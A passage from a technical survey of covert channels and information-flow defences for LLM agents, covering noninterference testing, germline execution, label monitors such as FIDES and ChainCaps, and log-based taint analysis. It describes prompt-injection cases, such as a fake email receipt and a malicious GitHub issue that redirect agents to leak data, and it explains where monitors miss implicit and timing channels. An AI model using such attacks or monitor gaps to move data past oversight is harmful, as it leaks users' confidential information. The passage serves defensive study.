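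Takashita then asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools. The agent had 143 in that session. It could see 43 at the start and had to use a search tool to load the other 100. The agent used the tools' descriptions to sort them into ten kinds of effect, such as writing files, using the network, contacting a person or starting another agent. The 43 initial tools covered all ten.

The shell, one of those 43 tools, could by itself write files, start processes, use the network, change the code repository and read secret environment settings. Removing every other tool with any of these five effects would therefore have left all five available. The other five kinds of effect required credentials that the shell did not have. Removing the shell alone would have prevented only the reading of secret settings, because other tools could produce every other effect.

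This was one session, and nobody independently checked the agent's classification. The ten categories are also too broad for finding covert channels. Changing an external service counts as a single effect, but 28 of the tools the agent had to load could do it, and each service may have its own quotas, locks and error messages. The extra tools could therefore add many rows and columns to a shared resource matrix without adding any of Takashita's effects.

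The inventory also includes sixty-six tools that could leave state behind when an agent's context is cleared, for instance by changing the repository, sending a message or scheduling a later run. Removing the agent's network tools would have closed none of these routes. The search must therefore keep what these tools leave behind as part of the state when a new session starts.

### Permissions that outlast their use

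A permission granted for one task may still be available when the agent starts another. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by comparing the permissions an agent has at each step with those it needs. A permission is stale if the agent needed it earlier but has no further legitimate use for it.

Suppose an agent must read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step needs one permission. Counting each unneeded permission once for every step at which it is available gives these totals:

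| Policy | Available too early | Stale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three at the start and keep them | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Grant each when needed and keep it | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Grant each when needed and withdraw it after the step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Granting permissions later halves the total but does not reduce the number of stale permissions, which only withdrawal removes. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 workflows they constructed. The total averaged 26 when permissions were granted at the start, 13 when they were granted later, and 0 when they were withdrawn. The first two policies each averaged 13 stale permissions by this count. The result follows from the definitions, so it confirms that the measure works as intended but does not show how common stale permissions are in practice.

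They also gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, an email task. After the model sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt that contained an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send it in all 12 runs with this instruction. The email went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. The model completed its original task every time. But this was one task with one model, and repeated runs under the same policy all had the same outcome. The policy that withdrew permissions also relied on the researchers knowing exactly what each step required.

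Making permissions expire would remove some of the dangerous sequences in the office. Suppose Personnel shares the calendar so that Support can arrange a customer's visit, and the permission ends once Support has checked the room. If Personnel later reads about a dismissal and books the same room, Support can't see the booking. Expiry would not help if Personnel made the booking while Support still had access.

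The expiry time can itself become a signal. If Support's access ends when Personnel finishes a task, Support can keep calling `check_room` to find out how long the task took. The company can avoid this by fixing the expiry time before Personnel reads any confidential records.

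## Testing whether a secret changes what others can observe

The search for dangerous sequences missed one route because its model left out the possibility that the secret affects whether Personnel shares the calendar. A more direct test is to change the secret in a running system and check whether Support observes anything different. This test is based on noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982.

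### Defining noninterference

The National Computer Security Center explains the definition using an abstract machine that several users share. Each input comes from one user, may change the machine's state and returns an output only to that user. Let X and Y be two users, and let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y. Y(w) is the output Y receives for that last input, if the machine began in its initial state. Deleting every input from X leaves a shorter sequence, written w/X. X is noninterfering with Y if the following holds for every such w:

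```
Y(w) = Y(w/X)
```

In words, Y always receives the same output as if X had never used the machine.

The office fails this test. Let X be Personnel, Y be Support and w be `book_room` followed by `check_room`. Support gets the answer "taken", but would get "free" without Personnel's booking. Noninterference has to hold for every sequence, so this one is enough to show interference.

The test can detect a delayed signal because w can have any length. If the calendar showed Support only yesterday's bookings, deleting Personnel's booking would still change what Support saw a day later.

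But the definition can miss leaks of data that exists before the run starts, such as the personnel file, because it deletes Personnel's inputs and leaves the initial state alone. If a faulty `check_room` printed a line from that file, deleting Personnel's calls wouldn't change the output, so the leak would go undetected. To fix this, the analyst can either count the creation of each record as an input from Personnel, which the deletion then removes, or require Support's outputs to be the same for any two personnel files. The second version is easier to test because it only takes two files.

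The test gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a secret changes what others can observe. To measure how fast a machine can leak secrets, Millen (1987) treated it as a communication channel and used the channel's capacity.

### Checking one step at a time

Nobody can check every sequence of inputs, but the Unwinding Theorem, which Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984, replaces sequences with single steps. Two states are Y-equivalent if Y gets the same output from both for the same input, and if giving both any further input leads to two states that are again Y-equivalent. No later series of inputs would then let Y tell the states apart. The theorem is that X is noninterfering with Y exactly when every input from X takes every state to one that is Y-equivalent to the original.

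To apply the theorem, the analyst decides which variables Y can see and treats two states as equivalent if those variables have the same values. According to the Center's guide, the analyst then has to prove three conditions, named here for convenience:

| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Step | From two equivalent states, any input leads to two equivalent states |
| Output | What Y receives depends only on variables Y can see |
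| Sender | An input from X never changes a variable Y can see |

In the office, Support can see the room slot S, the storage used Q and its own context C, but not the personnel file P or Personnel's context H. A given call to `book_room` meets the step condition because the slot ends up taken whatever the personnel file contains, and it meets the output condition because it returns nothing to Support. It fails the sender condition because it can change S from free to taken. `save_note` also fails the sender condition because it can change Q, while `read_personnel` meets it because it changes only H.

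If the analyst marked S as hidden from Support, `book_room` would meet the sender condition, but `check_room` would fail the output condition because its answer to Support depends on S. One of the conditions fails whichever way the analyst marks S, so the flow is real.

If the company withdraws `check_room` from Support, marking S as hidden works and the analysis no longer shows the booking channel. An analyst who still marked S as visible would get a false alarm. Millen describes this as the practical problem with unwinding, because a poor choice of what each user can see brings back false flows. The Center's guide lists avoiding false flows as an advantage of noninterference analysis, but that depends on making this choice well.

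When Support is the observer, the office needs twelve checks: the step condition for all six tools, the output condition for Support's three and the sender condition for Personnel's three. Each check must cover every state and every argument. *Relative Security* shows that unwinding can also disprove security. Its methods handle programs on processors that run some instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed.

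These checks treat `book_room` as an input from outside the machine. If the analyst includes the language model in the machine, the input becomes "Personnel takes its next turn". The step condition may then fail as well, because the model may book the room when given one personnel file and leave it free when given another. No specification shows whether the model will do this, so the analyst has to run it.

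### Why one log is not enough

Suppose a log shows that Personnel read about a dismissal and booked the slot, and that Support found the slot taken. An agent that books the slot every Friday could have produced this log, and so could one that books it only before a dismissal. Only the second agent's booking reveals the dismissal. To tell the two agents apart, the analyst needs a run in which the file mentions no dismissal.

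Noninterference is harder to check than a rule such as "never email a customer the word 'redundancy'", because a single log can show that such a rule was broken. Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty. A run in which the slot is taken and a run in which it is free may each be harmless. Together they show a leak if the personnel file was the only input that differed and the system has no randomness of its own.

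Collecting more logs doesn't fully solve the problem. If dismissals usually come at the end of a quarter, when managers also book rooms for budget meetings, bookings will correlate with dismissals even if the agent ignores the personnel file. In an experiment, the analyst can avoid this by varying the file while keeping the date the same.

### Both methods on one design

*An Experience Using Two Covert Channel Analysis Techniques on a Real System* (Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues, 1987) compared the shared resource matrix with a noninterference analysis by applying both to the same formal model of the Secure Ada Target, written in the specification language Gypsy. The design did not fully pass the noninterference analysis. The Center's guide cites the paper to show what happens when a real operating system "does not quite attain" noninterference.

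UC Davis uses the Secure Ada Target as an example of noninterference analysis. In that system, a sender can pass information to a receiver through object creation. Applying the definition of noninterference reveals this channel directly, because deleting the sender's input changes what the receiver reads. A matrix can indicate the same flow, but the analyst still has to work out the sequence of operations.

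The Center's guide compares the general costs of the two methods:

| | Shared resource matrix | Noninterference analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Plain descriptions, formal specifications or code | Formal specifications, possibly code |
| Checking one operation by itself | Cannot prove it secure | Possible |
| Main obstacle | Filling in the matrix from code by hand | Proofs by hand for a large system |

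The guide also calls noninterference analysis "optimistic", because the analyst tries to prove that there is no interference. This approach suits components that should be isolated more than it suits a kernel full of shared variables. An analyst could reasonably apply it to two agent sessions that share only a calendar and a quota, but for a single session that holds every secret and every tool, the proof would fail almost everywhere.

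### Turning the definition into an experiment

The analyst prepares two personnel files that differ only in the secret. One might record a dismissal meeting on Friday and the other a routine review on Friday, in the same format and at the same length. If one file were longer, the test might pick up the difference in length instead. The analyst then repeats these steps many times:

1. Restore the same calendar, storage and saved notes, and start both sessions with empty contexts.
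2. Choose one of the two files at random and give Personnel an ordinary task.
3. Run a fixed script in place of Support's model, which checks the room and uploads a small file.
4. Record everything the script receives, including error texts and delays.

A fixed script is better than a second agent because an agent's own variation would make a difference harder to detect. Choosing the file at random for each run keeps a model update halfway through from affecting one file's runs more than the other's. The analyst can also split the runs that used the same file into two groups. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the setup.

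For a tool that always behaves the same way, one pair of runs can be enough. But a language model usually makes some choices at random, so two runs can differ even with the same file. In that case, the probability that Support sees any given thing must be the same whichever file Personnel has. To test this, the analyst compares how often Support sees each thing with each file.

### How many runs the test needs

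Suppose Personnel books the slot in 50% of runs with the routine file and in 60% with the dismissal file. If p and q are the two rates, the analyst needs about this many runs with each file:

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the file makes no difference, the test wrongly reports a difference in 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test detects a true difference of this size in 80% of experiments. With rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 385 runs with each file, or 770 in total.

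| Rate with one file | Rate with the other | Runs with each file |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,316 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires about four times as many runs. Finding no difference does not rule out a small one. If Personnel books the slot in about half of the 385 runs with each file, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

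A rare event may never occur during a test. Suppose none of 300 runs produces an email that mentions the dismissal. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no such email would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but an agent that does 1,000 such tasks a week could still send ten of these emails in that time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without such an email.

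Support receives many kinds of information, and testing each one separately creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at 5% significance, 64% of experiments would have at least one false alarm. The analyst can compensate by testing each at 0.25%, which raises the number of runs needed from 385 to 732.

Comparing each observation separately can also miss a leak completely. Suppose that before a dismissal, Personnel books both the Thursday and Friday slots or neither, equally often. Otherwise it books exactly one, choosing each equally often. Each slot is then booked in half of all runs with either file, but anyone who checks both slots learns the secret. To catch such patterns, the analyst can train a program to guess the file from everything Support received, then test it on new runs. If its guesses are right clearly more than half the time, information has leaked.

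### Why random secrets and ordinary tasks miss channels

The two personnel files need to differ in something that could plausibly affect the agent's work, such as a dismissal, which gives a language model a reason to book a room. A random string is good for detecting copied text, but it gives the model no such reason.

The test result also depends on the starting state. If Personnel saves a one-gigabyte file, Support's small upload fails only if the storage was already within a gigabyte of its limit. With a 100-gigabyte quota and a random starting level, that happens in about 1% of runs, so even 300 runs would have a 5% chance of never producing the failure.

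Malicious tools can be designed to evade tests. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) made 52 versions of tools that did their advertised work but contained hidden code. A test with three calls and decoy data flagged only 28 of them. Those it missed included tools that waited before acting, reacted only to a marker in a document, or saved data from one call to leak in another.

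The analyst can use the matrix and the search to choose which states and sequences to try. To test the quota, the analyst would start with the storage almost full. The analyst can also replace Personnel's model with a script that books the room to send a 1 and leaves it free to send a 0. A few runs would then show whether the calendar can carry a signal. The analyst still needs the longer experiment to find out how often an agent reveals something during ordinary work.

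### Running a program without the secret

A system can produce an output in a run that never had the secret, instead of testing whether the secret affects that output. Devriese and Piessens proposed this in 2010 under the name secure multi-execution. The system runs a program once for each level of secrecy. Each copy gets real data up to its own level and dummy values for the rest, and the system releases only the copy's outputs that belong to that level. Public output therefore comes from a copy that never had confidential data, so it cannot depend on that data, whatever the program does.

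This can also block useful flows. Suppose a single agent did both office jobs. One copy would write to customers without access to the personnel file, and the other would have the file and report to a manager. Since Support can see the calendar, only the copy without the file could book rooms. But that copy wouldn't know that the manager needed a room for a dismissal meeting.

Aun and colleagues adapted the idea to tools whose own code may be malicious. A local MCP server often runs for a whole session, so one process receives the data from every call. In their example, a text-recognition tool receives a salary sheet in one call and an invoice in a later one. The tool is allowed to send the invoice to an outside recognition service, but not the salary sheet. Hidden code in the tool keeps the salary sheet and adds it to the request that sends the invoice. Checking the publisher's signature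 and the destination doesn't stop the leak, because the signature is valid and the service is permitted.

A new process for each call would remove the saved sheet. But it wouldn't help if one call contained both documents, with the sheet meant only for the agent. The researchers' scheme, germline execution, handles both cases:

1. The system loads the tool into a clean process, the germline, which never receives user data.
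2. For each call, it groups the possible recipients by which documents they may see. The recipients are the agent and the outside services the tool has declared. The grouping uses labels on the documents and never their contents.
3. It creates a temporary copy of the clean process for each group and supplies only the documents that group may see. For any other document, the copy gets the name but no contents.
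4. A trusted program called the broker delivers a request only if it comes from the copy assigned to that service.
5. The system destroys each copy when it has finished.

If a call contains both documents, one copy of the tool gets only the invoice and can contact the recognition service. A second copy gets both documents and returns a result to the agent. If hidden code in the second copy tries to send the salary sheet to the service, the broker doesn't deliver the request.

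### What the germline theorem guarantees

Aun and colleagues prove a form of noninterference for every outside service d. The requests that reach d are always a function of five things:

```
requests to d = F(call metadata,
                  documents d may see,
                  saved state d may depend on,
                  a fixed clock and random seed,
                  permitted replies)
```

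F depends on the tool's code and can be any function. The salary sheet isn't one of F's inputs, so changing the sheet cannot change the requests. If the tool has another source of randomness, changing the sheet cannot change the probabilities of the possible requests.

Only one copy can reach d. It starts from a process without user data, receives only permitted documents and saved state, and gets only permitted replies while it runs. Everything it sends must therefore come from permitted information. This proof does not depend on what the tool's code does, so it covers hidden code that no test has triggered.

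The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- A copy can communicate only through the broker.
- The germline has never held user data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the labels and the signature checks are correct.
- The metadata of a call is public. This includes the tool's name, its arguments, and the names and labels of documents.
- A reply from an outside service may contain anything that service is allowed to receive.

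The assumption about metadata limits what the scheme can do for the office. Personnel's decision to call `book_room`, and the time it chooses, are metadata. The scheme can stop hidden code in a calendar tool from passing on the personnel file, but it can't stop the language model from choosing a time based on what the file contains, so the booking channel would remain open.

Declaring the possible services in advance prevents a subtler leak. If the system created a copy for a service only after the copy with all the documents had tried to contact it, the arrival of a request could reveal one bit, even if the request's text was harmless. The researchers built a tool that used this leak to send a 64-bit secret, and the service recovered every bit. When the system created copies for all declared services, the service received no information about the secret.

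### What the tests found

The researchers ran 51 attacks three times each, for 153 runs with each form of protection:

| Protection | Runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check | 114 |
| Signature check and labels on results | 108 |
| Also limits on files and destinations | 51 |
| Also a new process for each call | 15 |
| Germline, but one copy with every document | 9 |
| Full germline scheme | 0 |

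They also tested Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and destinations a tool can reach. Its stronger settings blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted host. But the text-recognition tool leaked through its permitted service in all three trials under each of the seven settings. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as intended, since it isn't designed to control which documents go into a permitted request.

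The zero in the table is weaker evidence than zero in 153 independent runs would be. Every count for every type of attack is a multiple of three, as we would expect if all three runs of an attack always gave the same result. Zero in 51 independent cases would put the 95% upper limit at about 6%. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves instead of sampling them from real tools. Their detector looked for planted strings in plain text and several encodings, so it could miss a signal sent through the number of requests. The theorem is a better reason to trust the scheme, provided the software matches the mathematical model.

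The scheme also runs a paired test when a call needs several copies of the tool. The broker compares the requests that different copies send to the same service. If they differ, it can rerun the tool with the same clock, random seed and other inputs, changing only the documents the service may not see. For a deterministic tool, a remaining difference proves that the forbidden documents affected the request. A harmless tool that read the time and drew a random number produced a false proof in all 20 runs when the clock and seed were not fixed, and in none when they were. But the broker has nothing to compare for most calls, since 31 of the 33 ordinary calls in the main test needed only one copy.

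A call with one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. Each further copy added about 56 milliseconds. In 780 calls to four existing MCP servers, the results matched those of the unprotected servers, except for the time reported by a clock tool.

### Remote tools, memory and timing

The system can't copy a tool that runs on someone else's server, so it treats every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data that server may receive. In one test, this rule stopped a remote tool from leaking data it had kept from earlier calls. The rule also blocked all three public posts based on a harmless remote tool's replies, while labels based on the current call alone blocked only one. Many office calendars run on remote servers, so their replies would face the same restriction.

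Tools on the local machine lose anything they keep only in memory, because the system destroys each copy of a tool after the call. A tool can save information through the broker, which keeps a separate store for each set of clearances. Separate stores work for a private notebook but not for a shared booking calendar. If Support's copy can't read what Personnel's copy saved, `check_room` will report an occupied room as free, and Support may promise it to a customer.

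The prototype has no memory quota either, so the machine's free memory still belongs on the list of shared resources.

The theorem doesn't cover timing. When copies ran side by side, one could signal to another at 38 to 48 bits per second by affecting how long its work took. Running them one after another reduced this to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 512-bit encryption key would take about 14 minutes.

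## Following labels through a chain of tool calls

A paired test compares two runs that differ only in the secret. During ordinary work there is only one run, and the company wants to stop a forbidden flow before it reaches Support or a customer. A monitor, which is ordinary software outside the language model, can try to do this by labeling each piece of data with how secret it is or how far to trust its origin. The monitor checks the labels before each tool call and updates them afterwards.

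### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out rules for combining such labels in 1976. The labels have an order, in which A ⊑ B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Any two labels also have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Whatever a program computes from two values gets the join of their labels. Labels with such an order and joins form a lattice. (Mathematicians also require an opposite operation, but label tracking doesn't need it.)

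The office needs only two labels, because its policy lets Support and the outside world exchange information freely. "Private" data is for Personnel only, and "open" data is for anyone. Since open ⊑ private, a summary based on a private record and an open email is private.

Other companies may need finer labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes labels that list the people who may read a value. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text based on both. A trust label can list everyone who may have written a value. Its join is the union of the lists, because any of those people could have influenced the result.

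### One run, call by call

Suppose the company also gives Personnel the `send_email` tool so that it can write to employees. The personnel file is private, and all other labelled data starts as open. The monitor labels each tool result with the join of the labels on everything that went into the call, including the session's context, which the model used to write the arguments. It blocks any call that would send private data to the outside mailbox.

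| Step | Call | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personnel calls `read_personnel` and gets a record about a dismissal | Marks Personnel's context as private |
| 2 | Personnel calls `send_email` with the record pasted into the message | Blocks the call |
| 3 | Personnel calls `book_room` | Allows it |
| 4 | Support calls `check_room` and gets "taken" | Leaves Support's context open |
| 5 | Support calls `send_email` to tell a customer that the room is taken | Allows it |

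The monitor catches the copied record in step 2. It would also have caught a paraphrase, because the label comes from the context and doesn't depend on the wording.

The monitor missed the booking because the slot's status had no label. Personnel's private context influenced the booking, but the monitor had nowhere to record this. When Support checked the room, "taken" therefore looked like any other public result.

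If the slot does have a label, step 3 changes it to private. The result in step 4 is then private too, and the monitor can withhold it from Support. The monitor needs a list of the attributes each tool reads and a list of those it changes. The shared resource matrix contains this information, and the formal model by Costa and colleagues includes both lists for every tool. A missing entry in either list can hide a channel, as it can in the matrix.

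### FIDES

Labelling the whole context has an obvious drawback. One private record or untrusted email restricts everything the agent does for the rest of the session. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, tries to keep such data out of the context for as long as possible:

1. Software around each tool labels the parts of its result, such as the sender and body of an email.
2. If a part's label would make the context more restricted, FIDES stores that part in a hidden variable. The model gets only the variable's name.
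3. The model can use this name as an argument in a later call. FIDES inserts the contents just before the call, and they keep their own label.
4. The model can send a question about the variable to a second language model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
5. If the model must see the contents to decide what to do next, it can reveal the variable. The context then takes on the variable's label.
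6. FIDES checks each call against a policy before carrying it out.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent fetches the emails into variables, has the second model summarise them, and sends the variable that holds the summary. A malicious email could still distort the summary, but it could not make the agent send a different message to somebody else, because the model that chose the tool calls never received the email's text.

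The policies combine two rules. Under the trust rule, the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced that action. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may send data to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination has permission to read the data.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues let the agent send an email that broke the confidentiality rule as long as the context was trusted. They reasoned that no attacker could have caused such an email, so the user presumably wanted it. This would be a poor policy for the office because personnel records are trusted data, and Personnel could read one and email it to a customer by mistake. The company would need to apply the confidentiality rule without this exception.

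#### What FIDES guarantees

The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. It holds if repeating the exact steps of an actual run with different secret data, but the same initial open data, produces the same open data at the end. A tool that copied the personnel file into a shared folder would fail this test, because the folder's contents would change with the file.

The booking passes this test. If the steps are "read the record, then book the slot", the slot is taken whatever the record contains. Noninterference is stricter because it also covers the different steps the agent might choose after reading a different record.

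Let d₁ and d₂ be two starting states with the same open data. Let g₁ and g₂ be the changes that the agent's steps make when it starts from each:

```
Explicit secrecy:  g₁(d₁) and g₁(d₂) have the same open data
Noninterference:   g₁(d₁) and g₂(d₂) have the same open data
```

The difference between g₁ and g₂ is the implicit flow. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who observes the sequence of calls may still learn something from it. Their model also excludes timing and the length of network messages, and assumes that the language model always gives the same response to the same input.

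#### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (a workspace, travel, banking and Slack) and 36 malicious tasks that an attacker tries to get the agent to carry out. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, and none succeeded with the policies on. But Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, so the labels were almost certain to cover every attack. A real company would have to label its data without knowing the attacks.

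An agent without hidden variables also stopped every attack once it had labels and policies. The variables mainly help it complete more tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks, in percent, using the reasoning model o1:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Label on the whole context, policies on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
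| FIDES, policies on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |
| Tasks FIDES should be able to complete | 95.0 | 90.0 | 56.2 | 57.1 |

FIDES reduced average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 61%. With GPT-4o, completion fell to 50%. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3%, but this was measured with FIDES's policy checks turned off.

The last row counts tasks for which the agent can choose its calls without reading untrusted text. Many banking tasks don't qualify, because the agent has to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES then blocks the payment. Both models are old, and a newer one would probably use the variables better in the workspace and travel tasks, but in banking and Slack, FIDES with o1 was already at or near the limit. Letting the agent reveal yes-or-no answers from the second model might raise that limit, but the tested version didn't allow this.

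### Tracking destinations with ChainCaps

A label such as "private" doesn't specify what an agent may do with a value. A salary table might be fine to display to the user or save in one folder, but not to email. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, therefore attach to each value a list of the destinations it may still reach, which they call its budget. When a tool combines several inputs, the budget B of its output is the intersection of theirs:

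```
B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ ... ∩ B(input k)
```

Pass(tool) is the set of destinations that the tool's output may ever reach. Suppose an agent summarises a salary table, which it may only display, along with public news, which it may send anywhere. The summary may only be displayed, so ChainCaps blocks an attempt to email it. No series of tools can add a destination that one of the original sources lacked, except with a signed permission that works once, for one particular request.

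Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more compact than labels. With ten independent kinds of destination, a system that gives each value a single label needs 1,024 labels to cover every combination, while a budget needs ten yes-or-no entries. This criticism is fair for labels such as "private" and "open", but it applies less to the lists of readers in FIDES, which, like budgets, combine by intersection.

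ChainCaps was tested with five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, each run three times. Without protection, between 25% and 68% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. ChainCaps reduced this to between 0% and 4.8%. The agents completed all the harmless tasks without protection and 96% to 100% with it.

This loss looks much smaller than FIDES's, but the two systems were tested on different tasks, and the result depended on experts describing the tools. With naive descriptions, only half of the harmless tasks succeeded. On a harder set of harmless scenarios, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%. Resetting the context's budget between tasks reduced this to 20%.

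Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks against ChainCaps and their own version of FIDES. On the GPT-5.1 recordings, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks and the FIDES version blocked 16.1%. That version used simple labels and left out much of the real system, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as a whole.

ChainCaps's guarantee does not cover covert channels or implicit flows. In the office example, it could block a booking after Personnel reads a record, but only if someone had listed the calendar as a destination. Otherwise, it would miss the booking for the same reason as the simple monitor.

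### Labelling whole tools with SAMOS

Labelling individual values takes a lot of work. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes labelling only the tools. Its system, SAMOS, is a gateway between an AI application and its MCP servers. Each tool has one high-or-low label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for what it writes. The gateway also keeps a label for the whole session and updates it after every call.

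Ntousakis applies this to a known attack on the GitHub MCP server. A user asks an agent to handle the issues in a public repository. One issue contains instructions to collect information from the user's private repositories and publish it. Under SAMOS, reading the public issue gives the session a low label. When the agent then tries to read a private repository, the gateway blocks the call.

The same rule would stop a user who wanted help with a public issue and a private repository in one session. Ntousakis suggests using separate sessions for public and private work. The same GitHub tool also reads both public and private repositories, so its developers would have to split it in two or make it report each file's confidentiality. The thesis describes this one case and doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block.

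Coarse labels could catch the booking. If the administrator marks `book_room` as writing to a low destination, the gateway can refuse the call in any session that has read a personnel record. Personnel could not then book a room for anyone whose record it had read.

### Why labelling every decision blocks almost everything

A label on the room slot still doesn't close the booking channel if the label changes only when somebody makes a booking. Compare two possible runs:

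| Personnel file | What Personnel does | Slot's label | What Support gets from `check_room` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Books the slot | Private | A refusal |
| Routine review | Leaves the slot free | Open | "Free" |

Support can still tell the two files apart, because the refusal now means the same as "taken". In the second run, Personnel's decision not to book also depended on the private record, but Personnel made no call, so the monitor had nothing to label.

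To cover inaction, the monitor would have to treat both runs the same way. As soon as Personnel reads a record, the monitor must mark as private everything that Personnel could change from then on, whether or not Personnel changes it. In the office, that means the room slot and the storage quota, so Support could no longer check the room or receive the result of an upload.

The monitor could instead keep the slot and the quota open and refuse any call from Personnel that might change them. After reading one record, Personnel could read more records but could not book a room or save a note. Costa and colleagues likewise conclude that full noninterference would roughly mean that, after using any tool that may read secrets, the agent could not use any tool that may change something public.

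The AgentDojo results give some idea of how much labels can reduce task completion. The agent with a label on its whole context treated each later call as influenced by everything it had read, and its completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 87.6% to 17.1%. On travel tasks it fell only from 82% to 75%, because the policies allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. These labels tracked trust instead of secrecy, but secrecy labels spread in the same way.

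Hiding data from the model can reduce the problem. For example, a manager's booking request might contain only a date and a number of seats. But some tasks need a small amount of private information. To choose a suitable room for the employee with the knee operation, the agent has to know whether stairs are difficult for them.

FIDES has a second model answer yes or no, and the label records that the answer can carry at most one bit. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer. However, the label doesn't count how many answers the agent has received. The join of two yes-or-no labels is still a yes-or-no label, even though two answers can reveal two bits. A company that wants to limit the total information revealed would have to count the answers separately.

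Another option is to check what each change reveals. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack based on inaction. The attacker fills a shared page with true and invented facts about someone and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent refuses to delete some entries, which shows the attacker that they are true.

The FlowSeal defence labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares something. If necessary, a separate language model compares the protected records with the proposed output. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack leaked 34.7% of the targeted items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal let through at most 3.3% of items. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 75.9% under the best other defence. The approach is promising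 for shared documents, but it relies on a language model to recognise what a change would reveal, and nobody can prove that the model always will.

### Inferring influence from the log

A company could also let the agent work and look for suspicious influence afterwards. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a completed run. It looks for links between untrusted sources, such as web pages, and sensitive actions, such as sending an email. It works in three stages:

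1. It builds a graph of how data moved between calls, including data that the agent saved in one session and retrieved in another.
2. For each sensitive action, it checks whether content from the source appears in the arguments. It looks for planted strings, copied text and text with a similar meaning.
3. If it finds no such content, it gives a language model two versions of the agent's history. In the second, a neutral text such as "No relevant information found" replaces the source. The model then judges whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

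The third stage handles implicit flows. In one test scenario, a poisoned search result contains an instruction for an agent to submit its findings to an outside address before running any code. The agent does so, but its message contains none of the instruction's text. NeuroTaint infers that the agent would not have sent the message without the search result.

Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks. The source influences the action in half of the scenarios, while in the rest both occur without that influence.

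| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Influence found, all types (200 cases) | 187 | 108 |
| Influence found, implicit control flow only (40 cases) | 37 | 17 |
| False alarms (200 cases) | 16 | 106 |

The baseline mainly checked whether a path led from a labelled source to a sensitive tool. It raised no alarms in 4 of the 20 frameworks, which may reflect how the researchers connected it to those frameworks. FIDES is also designed to block calls during a run, so the results don't show how well it prevents attacks.

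Of the 13 cases that NeuroTaint missed, 10 involved content that the agent had reworded several times, retrieved from memory or otherwise changed beyond easy recognition. The other three were implicit flows. The benchmark also included 14 harmless cases in which the agent's output covered the same topic as the source but didn't come from it, and NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14. Such overlaps could be much more common in an office where most documents concern the same few projects than in the benchmark.

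In the office example, the analyst would have to mark the personnel file as a source and `book_room` as a sensitive action. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on content from attackers rather than on secrets, so its accuracy on this task is unknown.

Even a correct alarm would be evidence of influence, not proof, because the language model in the third stage predicts what the agent would have done, and its stated confidence isn't a measured probability. Only a paired test could show whether the agent would have booked the room anyway.

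A negative result is also inconclusive. NeuroTaint replaces one source at a time. If two documents each give the agent enough reason to book the room, replacing either one makes no difference, so NeuroTaint may miss both. It also starts its analysis only when the agent takes a sensitive action, so it would not examine a run in which Personnel left the room free because of what it had read.

### Harmless results that reveal a secret together

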